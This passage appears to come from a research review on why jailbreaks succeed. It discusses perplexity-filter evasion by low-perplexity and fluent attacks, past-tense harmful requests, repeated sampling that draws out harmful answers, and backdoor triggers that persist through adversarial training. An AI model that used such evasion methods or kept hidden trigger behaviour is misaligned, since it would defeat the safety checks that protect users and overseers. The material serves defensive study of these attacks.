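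Attackers can also search for strings with low perplexity. In the 2023 tests, these strings passed the simple filter almost every time and the windowed one less reliably, but the jailbreaks then succeeded less often. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used an easier goal, making a model write the word "purple" after it had been trained not to. Ordinary attack strings were easy to separate from natural prompts, but attacks adapted to the filter produced prompts with much lower perplexity than natural ones. An attack can therefore work without low probability. These prompts would still fail a typicality test, because their perplexity is unusually low.

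Fluent attacks are harder for the hypothesis to explain. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. The detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks.

### Rare in language or rare in training

The hypothesis is more plausible if "probability" refers to the examples used in safety training. A harmful request in the past tense is ordinary English, but a fixed set of refusal examples may not include any. Such a request would then fall outside the training data, like a grey background for a network trained on MNIST. Hu and colleagues found that broader coverage reduced the success rate of inpainting, from 54% with one generated prompt per harmful behaviour to 22% with 16 different prompts.

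They also claim that the training prompts must come from the most likely part of the distribution. Training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped inpainting on 78% of requests, while training on the 16 least effective stopped it on 39%. But they ranked the prompts by how readily each drew a harmful answer, not by how natural it was, so the result is better evidence that adversarial training needs strong attacks.

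Some failures need no unusual input. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to the original models many times and got at least one harmful answer for 29% of requests to Qwen and 37% to Llama 3. Safety training normally covers such requests, but the models still gave harmful answers on rare occasions, and repeated sampling was enough to find them.

A planted trigger is the opposite case, an input so rare that training may never include it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training failed to remove a hidden behaviour set off by such a trigger, and sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger better.

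Attacks on activations may elicit such behaviour without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models in which another team had planted triggers for harmful answers. In one model, ordinary preference training raised the average safety score of triggered answers from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding attacks on activations raised it to 2.7. The researchers did not need to know the trigger, but they needed examples of the kind of harmful answer to look for.
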